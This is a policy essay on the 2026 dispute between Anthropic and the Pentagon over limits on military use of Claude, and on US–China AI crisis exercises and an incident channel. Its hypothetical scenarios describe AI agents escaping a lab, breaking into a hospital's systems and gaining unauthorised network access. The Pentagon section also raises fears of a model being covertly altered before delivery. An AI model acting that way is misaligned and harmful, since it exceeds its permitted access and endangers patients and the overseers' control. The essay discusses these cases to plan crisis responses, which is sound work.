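Anthropic and the Pentagon got on well until they discussed a new deployment. Both restrictions were in force throughout that period. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

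From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

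At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

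Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position.

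The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

A day later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude to the armed forces at nominal cost, with help from the company's engineers, until the forces could replace it. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had dismissed OpenAI's reported safety arrangements with the Pentagon as "safety theater". The offer deserves more weight than the apology, because a company that wanted to use the military's dependence as leverage probably would not have made it.

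In his memorandum, Michael explained why the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic. He feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

The lawsuit dispelled the fear that Anthropic could remotely interfere with a deployed model, since the company has no access to one. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. That is harder to rule out, because testers can miss a rare or well-hidden fault. But the government also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

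Michael based the claim about an approval role on a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic may have seen this as a concession, since it allowed exceptions to its own rule, but a general could just as easily conclude that he would have to call a company in the middle of a battle. The remark about active operations came from an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

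### Who decides what is acceptable?

The government bases its case on accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money and courts can stop an unlawful order, but citizens cannot vote out a supplier's chief executive. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to learn several sets of rules and might find in a crisis that they could not use the tool they had trained with. An enemy could also act while lawyers were still settling what "autonomous" meant.

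In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions would add little to existing policy except a private company's right to interpret it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the uncertainty is itself a burden when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

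Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but it has studied Claude more closely than any customer can. It believes Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law permits that use, because mistakes can kill people and cannot be reversed.

Anthropic argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials might lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about each citizen. Until recently no agency had enough staff to combine them into a profile of everyone, but software could now do it. The executive branch is also the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, so a promise of lawful use gives little assurance to a company that cannot see the use. If a company turns down a contract, the government can still buy from someone else.

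The government is right that a supplier should not approve individual operations, and Anthropic says it never wanted to. But a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, as Anthropic argues. These positions conflict mainly when the military cannot easily do without the product. Hegseth's six-month deadline expired in late August, but the Pentagon was still using Claude about a month later, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

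A better contract could ease this problem by defining the prohibited uses precisely enough that nobody had to phone for permission, and by guaranteeing service for a fixed period after either side ended the agreement. It would not satisfy a defence secretary who objects in principle to any restriction.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

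| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government punished the company for criticising it and had no basis for expecting sabotage | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would build unwanted limits into Claude |
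| Result | The designation under this law was unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The rulings differ partly because the judges disagreed about whether motive matters. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law in its own case depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic objects that this reading could cover every government contractor. The objection is strong for AI labs, which all train their models to refuse some requests. Under that reading, the label would depend largely on whether the defence secretary trusts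 the company.

The California ruling also shows the harm poor communication can do. Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if given a chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In three months of emails about how the Pentagon could use Claude, the two sides apparently never established what changes Anthropic could make to the model.

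On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, other federal agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon may refuse it.

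### The agreements with other companies

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The announcement did not include Anthropic. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for networks that carry secret and other highly sensitive information, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026).

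Some of these companies build leading models, while others are better known for chips or cloud computing, so they had different reasons to care about restrictions on use.

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wording on use | Many military uses allowed, with two prohibited | "Lawful operational use" | "Lawful operational use" |
| How the company can check use | No direct view | Embedded staff, by OpenAI's account | Not stated in the announcement |
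| Value | Up to $200 million over two years | Not announced | Not announced |

The announcement of the first seven agreements used the phrase "lawful operational use" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026), which is close to what Anthropic had refused to accept. The other companies' contracts may still contain restrictions, since a contract can have narrower terms than its press release. The Pentagon did not publish the contracts or say which models would run first.

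Having more suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to replace one that withdraws, but competition can also discourage labs from admitting what their models do badly. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A lab that hears this learns that if it describes a weakness, it can lose business to a rival whose model has the same weakness but who doesn't mention it. The Pentagon would then get less candid advice from each of its eight suppliers. It could counter this by making the disclosure of known failures a condition of every contract.

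### Trusted by one office and not another

Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute, even though other Commerce Department offices removed the company's products in early March and the department sent it the export-control directive in June.

The agreement could survive because CAISI and Anthropic ask less of each other. CAISI looks for dangers in a model and does not need it to work in battle, so it can treat a refusal as a test result. Anthropic does not have to approve how CAISI uses the answers. Self-interest may also help explain the agreement, since a company in court against one department benefits from being seen to cooperate with another.

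The Pentagon was also divided. News reports in the California court record indicate that the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools throughout the controversy. Lin took the government's continued interest in Mythos as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. That is a reasonable inference about the leadership, but the employees may have relied on the tools without trusting Anthropic, because they had nothing as good to use in a war.

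### Staff, customers and foreign governments

Anthropic sent a costly signal when it risked billions of dollars to keep two restrictions. The decision showed people who worried about military AI that the company would keep its word under pressure, and it showed the Pentagon that the company would put its own rules ahead of its customer's wishes.

Some employees of rival labs took Anthropic's side. In Washington, staff at OpenAI and Google filed a supporting brief in their personal capacities, although both companies supplied the Pentagon. In California, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of AI. The signatories were few in an industry with many thousands of workers, and were presumably among the most concerned. Still, their support for Anthropic shows that a lab's dealings with one military can divide its staff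 from its management.

Customers reacted mainly to the government's anger. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and many were afraid of being associated with the company, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. This shows that customers dislike being caught between a lab and a government that can punish them, but not that they dislike labs that work closely with the military.

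The evidence about foreign governments is thinner and mostly indirect. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the BBC's report, says that some American allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven. A dispute between an American company and an American department therefore changed a system that other countries relied on. The export controls in June had already shown that Washington could interrupt access for customers abroad.

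A foreign defence ministry has reason to worry that a lab close to the Pentagon may serve American forces first in a crisis, and that a lab that falls out with the Pentagon may lose contractors, money or permission to export. The ministry can protect itself to some extent by running its own copy of a model, but it would still depend on the lab, and perhaps on the US government, for the next version.

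## Why simulation exercises are hard to organise between rivals

A foreign defence ministry that depends on an American lab can ask to rehearse a failure with it if the ministry's country is on good terms with the United States. A Chinese ministry and an American lab would struggle to agree even on who should attend. The warning by Shoker and colleagues about low-trust settings can be checked against a few exercises that rival governments have held, which show fairly clearly which parts of an exercise distrust can stop.

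### The hospital exercise, played by rivals

In the invented exercise where an AI agent breaks into a hospital, the agent might belong to an American lab and the hospital might be in Chengdu, China. American officials would then object that the script makes their country the culprit. They might propose that a Chinese lab's agent break into a hospital in Ohio instead, but Chinese officials would object for the same reason. Someone has to have caused the crisis, and a leaked script would look like an accusation by one government or a confession by the other.

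If the rivals agree on a script, each government has to decide whom to send. The domestic exercise was useful because its players were the people who would make the decisions in a real emergency, but a hostile state could use the gaps it exposed. If that state heard how long the doctor's staff could keep working with paper records, it would know how long an attack had to last. Real officials also reveal habits that no document records, such as which ministry the others wait to hear from before speaking.

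A government can hide its real policy by telling its players to bluff. Suppose Chinese observers think there is a 50% chance that Washington would retaliate within a day for an attack on a hospital, and that half of American teams play honestly while the other half pretend they would retaliate whatever the real policy is. If the team retaliates in the game, Bayes' rule raises the observers' estimate only to 67%, because the team may be bluffing. If the team holds back, the observers know that it is playing honestly and that the real policy is restraint. Honest players with a cautious policy therefore reveal the most, and their government may leave the exercise with a weaker deterrent.

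Attending also carries political risk at home. Critics can easily use a photograph of a general with a rival's officers against him, and he cannot show that meeting them kept a crisis from growing.

The labs also face legal problems. American export rules treat sharing controlled technical details with a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in California. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid disclosing an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker, so the hospital's computer manager might break the law by telling the American lab how the lab's agent got in. The same rules require suppliers of network products in China to report flaws to the government within two days. An American lab that warns such a supplier must assume that Chinese officials will soon learn of the flaw, perhaps before anyone has fixed it.

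| Stage | What happens between rivals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the scenario | Each side refuses to play the culprit | Distrust |
| Choosing the players | Retired or junior people come in place of those who decide | Distrust; politics at home |
| First warning | Works, because the lab only has to give an address and a time | None |
| Returning the hospital's password | Works | None |
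| Handing over the record of what the agent did | Fails, or produces a record too short to use | Law; the lab's fear of competitors |
| Deciding whether to stop every agent | Players hide who has the authority | Distrust |
| Public statement | Works if both sides agreed on the wording beforehand | Politics at home |
| List of repairs | Each side keeps its own list secret | Distrust |

The stages that remain are the warning and the password, which would help the patients most in the first hour. Two rivals could rehearse both without learning much about each other.

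### Telling distrust apart from other obstacles

Comparing rivals with allies helps separate legal obstacles from distrust. The AUKUS partners trusted each other with copies of their AI models, yet they still needed a new exemption from American arms-export rules. More trust would not have removed this legal barrier, and a US–China exercise would face a stricter one.

Simulation exercises are also expensive, whether the participants are friends or rivals. A four-hour exercise takes most of a day if an interpreter repeats every sentence, and flights add to the cost. No government with a frontier AI industry would abandon an exercise because of cost alone, but a small lab might.

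Unequal capability is harder to classify. The leading side has more to lose by showing what it can do, while the other side may not want to reveal how far behind it is. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In his view, this complicates any talks about cooperation. The gap between the United States and Norway is much wider, but it causes less trouble because Norway is not trying to overtake the United States. Inequality seems to matter mainly when the two countries are competing, which means that distrust causes much of the difficulty here too.

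Distrust can also be written into law, and the law can remain in force after the distrust has faded. A 1999 US law forbids the Pentagon to hold exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing them to any of several listed subjects, including advanced combat operations and nuclear operations. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. An American officer today may therefore have to decline to discuss a listed subject even with a Chinese colleague he trusts completely.

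### Exercises that rivals have held

In 2011 American and Chinese officials played two cyber games through the think tanks CSIS, in Washington, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), in Beijing. CICIR is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, so the games were only loosely unofficial. The Guardian reported in April 2012 that people from the State Department and the Pentagon had taken part with their Chinese counterparts. In the first game, each side described what it would do after an attack by a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In the second, the players knew the attack had come from the other side. James Lewis of CSIS told the newspaper that the first game went well and the second not so well.

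This is the closest thing to a test of the problem of blame in the public record, but it is only one organiser's impression of two games. No full account of the moves seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what either side held back. The reason the games stopped is not public either. The two governments set up an official working group on cyber issues in 2013. China suspended it in May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The dialogue between the think tanks, which had begun in 2009, continued.

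NATO and Russia managed a longer series, holding five exercises on missile defence between 2004 and 2012: one each in Colorado, the Netherlands and Moscow, and two in Germany. Officers practised defending troops on a joint NATO-Russia operation against short- and medium-range missiles. The attacker was a third party, so neither side had to play the enemy. Because the exercises took place largely on computers, neither side had to show how well its real interceptors worked.

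The officers learned to use common procedures, but exercises about a third party's missiles could not settle a more important dispute. In the same years, Russia demanded a legal guarantee that the American missile shield in Europe would never be aimed at its own nuclear missiles, and NATO refused. The series paused after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, resumed in 2012, and ended when NATO suspended practical cooperation after the annexation of Crimea in 2014.

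China's part in RIMPAC, the large naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii every two years, was on a bigger scale but avoided sensitive subjects. China sent four ships in 2014 and five in 2016. Its sailors joined in gunnery, medical work and rescue drills, but the 1999 act kept them out of anything more advanced. In 2014 China also sent an uninvited surveillance ship, which watched the exercise from international waters. This looked like bad faith to many Americans, although the United States does the same off the Chinese coast. Admiral Samuel Locklear, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, pointed out that the surveillance was legal.

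In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the RIMPAC naval exercise, calling this an initial response to the militarisation of the South China Sea. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called the decision very unconstructive and described China's facilities there as defensive and smaller than American bases in Hawaii and Guam. Congress then wrote the exclusion into law. China cannot take part again until the defence secretary certifies that it has stopped reclaiming land in the area, removed its weapons from the reclaimed islands and spent four years helping to stabilise the region.

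Washington had treated the invitation as a reward it could withdraw, and nothing that happened during the exercise seems to have caused the exclusion. Treating an invitation this way is reasonable for a naval parade, but it would be a mistake for a rehearsal for an AI emergency, because the two sides would lose the rehearsal just as an emergency became more likely.

These cases show that rivals can organise exercises, even with serving officers, if a third party is to blame for the crisis in the scenario and neither side brings its equipment, so they don't support a strong version of the workshop's claim. The claim is more plausible for exercises about a crisis between the players themselves, the kind two AI powers would most need.

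There is very little evidence from AI itself. Most of the activity has been track 2 dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, with former officials and academics among the participants. In 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms. A glossary is useful preparation for an exercise, but it doesn't test how anyone behaves. Full US–China AI crisis games with published moves and results are hard to find, though some may have taken place in private.

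### The call that China declined

An exercise might teach two governments how to reach each other, but either can still refuse to talk. The United States and China already knew how to reach each other on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Just afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined.

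The Pentagon said it had acted responsibly by seeking a conversation at once, and that lines of communication matter most at moments like this. The Chinese defence ministry replied that the United States had used force against a civilian airship, in breach of international practice, and had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. The United States had also put off contact the day before, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing.

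Some Chinese officials and scholars object more generally that a reliable hotline encourages American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer, much as a seat belt may encourage a driver to speed. If Beijing wants the Americans to stay away, some risk is useful to it. American analysts more often attribute China's silence to its chain of command, in which an officer may not speak to a foreign government until the party leadership has decided what to say.

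These explanations call for different remedies. If the officer lacks authority, the leaders can give it to him in advance, and a drill would show whether they had done so. If silence is a protest or a deliberate source of risk, the line can pass every test and still go unanswered after the next collision. Beijing may be more willing to answer after an AI incident, because it gains little by leaving Washington uncertain about an agent that neither government controls. But if the agent has damaged something in China, the leadership may again want to show anger before it answers.

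### Ways to lower the risk, and what they cost

The 2011 games relied on a think tank as host, and organisers can go further by inviting only retired officials and academics, who can speak freely and whose statements a government can disown. But in the hospital exercise, a retired general wouldn't know the current duty number, and his promise to keep the police away would bind nobody. The exercise is also useful only if officials read his report, and he cannot make them read it.

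Holding an exercise in a neutral country means neither side controls the venue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI in May 2024. However, the host country may overhear much of the discussion, and a neutral venue does not change who causes the crisis in the exercise's scenario.

Organisers can avoid blaming a real country by inventing countries, as Locked Shields does. The players will all guess which of them is meant, but the script is less embarrassing if it leaks. However, players cannot then test real telephone numbers, laws or ministries, and most of the faults that the domestic exercise exposed were of that kind.

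A fourth method is for each government to play the same script at home, with its real decision-makers, and then exchange a page of answers. Each could say how soon it would warn the other and which office would make the call, without letting the other side watch how its officials behave. But each side can edit its answers to look better, and because the teams don't interact, the exercise can't reveal how they might misunderstand each other, which is a large part of what makes a crisis dangerous. The governments could at least exchange sealed answers at the same moment, so that neither could adjust its own after reading the other's.

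If the script allows only accidents, no government has to play an aggressor. NATO and Russia did something similar by assigning the missiles in their exercises to a third party, and their series lasted longest. But the hard decision in the hospital scenario comes when the victim cannot tell an accident from an attack, and with an accident-only script the players know from the start that it was an accident.

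The simplest drill tests only whether a message arrives, not what a minister will do with it. Operators in Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour, using texts chosen to have no political meaning. A test like this reveals almost no secrets, yet it finds dead batteries, wrong numbers and missing interpreters.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China could now try these methods on an agreement they reached at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI talks. The first talks took place in September, led by Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, describes the talks as part of consultations on trade.

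At the end of the leaders' summit that month, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Chinese accounts continued to call it artificial intelligence. Expectations were modest. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

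ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Having economic officials handle AI incidents may make the subject less threatening. It could also cause confusion if an agent from a private lab is found in a military network, because the Treasury and the Pentagon might each expect the other to call.

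#### What happened in November

The next exchange was due in November, and VOA reported that it was expected to take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be limited cooperation, with officials sharing testing methods but not the models.

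Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but there were no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The separate exchange between officials had still not taken place by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. udn gave its date as the 27th.

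| Question about the channel | What was public by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| When does it open? | No date |
| What triggers it? | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Who answers? | Not announced |
| What follows an alert? | Not announced |
| Has anyone tested or used it? | No public sign of either |
| Is a drill planned? | No public plan |

In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's November speech gave no start date for the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about the channel's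 staffing. The governments may have settled some of this in private, and they have good reasons to keep a duty phone number secret. They have less reason to hide which incidents count as serious, since the labs have to know what to report.

#### Choosing a trigger

Experts interviewed by VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a call was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would lead to a call under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

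A low threshold could bury an urgent warning under minor notices, as in domestic reporting, while a high one might delay the first message until patients are already in danger. A sensible compromise would be to let technical staff exchange routine notices and to reserve urgent calls for incidents that affect hospitals, power grids and similar infrastructure. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would have incidents that affect nuclear command systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

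Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own labs report serious incidents. In an invented example, an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network. There is an 80% chance that its lab notices within a day, a 70% chance that the lab then tells its government, a 60% chance that officials decide to warn Beijing, and a 90% chance that the warning reaches somebody who can act. All four steps succeed about 30% of the time. If drills made the last step certain, the figure would rise only to 34%. A domestic law that raised the chance of the lab reporting to 95% would increase it to 41%.

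That is a reason to do more than test the line, though the governments should still test it because doing so takes little effort. It is also a reason to give the number to an office rather than a person. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director this autumn after a series of technology outages.

#### Accident or attack?

Sisson divides the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. Telling the two apart will be the channel's hardest task. Bessent has said that Chinese AI models are being used in cyberattacks, and Chinese officials have as little reason to trust American assurances. If Beijing reports that an agent has escaped from a Chinese lab, American officials may suspect that the agent is acting on instructions.

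A warning is more believable if it contains something the victim can check. The sender might list the addresses the agent is using and promise that the agent will stop at 14:00. If it does stop, the victim has some evidence of good faith, because a government using the "accident" as cover would have given up the attack and the machines behind it. The evidence is weaker if the attacker already had what it wanted. An honest government whose lab has lost control may also be unable to keep the promise, so the two sides should agree beforehand that failing to stop an agent is not proof of lying.

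The American and Chinese governments could practise exchanging warnings with a script that blames a third country's lab for an agent that breaks into one American and one Chinese hospital. Each government would send a single warning and a single correction to the other. Neither would have to name the official who can shut down a lab. The exercise wouldn't cover what happens when one side is to blame, but it would give the operators practice translating a technical warning under time pressure.

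#### What "human involvement" means

The United States and China could test a separate understanding from Shenzhen by exchanging written answers. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. The first would cover a drone's choice of route, while the second might not cover an individual strike.

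VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. In the Xinhua quote given by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that he wanted to keep AI under human control and did not mention the armed forces. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

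Each government could take ten invented cases and write down whether each had enough human involvement. In one case, an officer approves a list of 50 targets in two minutes. In another, a commander approves an operation and the software chooses the moment to fire. By exchanging answers, the two governments would learn where they mean different things by "enough human involvement", without revealing what either can do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write those scenarios first, separately if necessary.

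### Are the talks a way to stall or to spy?

History supports the sceptics in Washington. China declined the call in 2023, and the Geneva meeting of 2024 led to no regular series. Officials can also spend years discussing definitions while both countries build more powerful systems, and a government that expects to lose an argument about regulation may use the talks as an excuse to wait.

Beijing has a similar complaint. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, including those on chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington wants reassurance about Chinese models and intends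 to give nothing in return.

But stalling helps one side only if the other holds back while they talk. Neither government has suspended its chip policy or AI programmes for the talks, and the new controls show that Washington did not feel obliged to wait. So far, delay has gained neither side much. That could change if either government postponed its own safety rules until the two had agreed on the "joint guardrails", so both would do better to let domestic rules go ahead.

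The fear of espionage has more substance. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports for the South China Morning Post that former American officials have defended the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade an American senator, but a Chinese security official who reads it will expect the American delegation to look for weaknesses, and will choose his own delegates with that in mind.

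As in any diplomatic talks, rivals in a joint exercise can learn things from each other, though each side can decide what its people bring into the room. The risk of revealing sensitive information grows with the depth of the exercise. An expert who explains why a safeguard failed may help an attacker, while an operator who acknowledges a test message reveals almost nothing. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and this favours short notices in a fixed format over long technical discussions.

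Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. McGuire suspects that the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. Both may be right about negotiations, but testing the line requires much less, and it would help show whether a government is being cautious or stalling. A government can plausibly cite secrecy when it refuses to discuss its models, chips or chain of command, but it would have trouble explaining why it could not answer a two-line test message on an agreed date.
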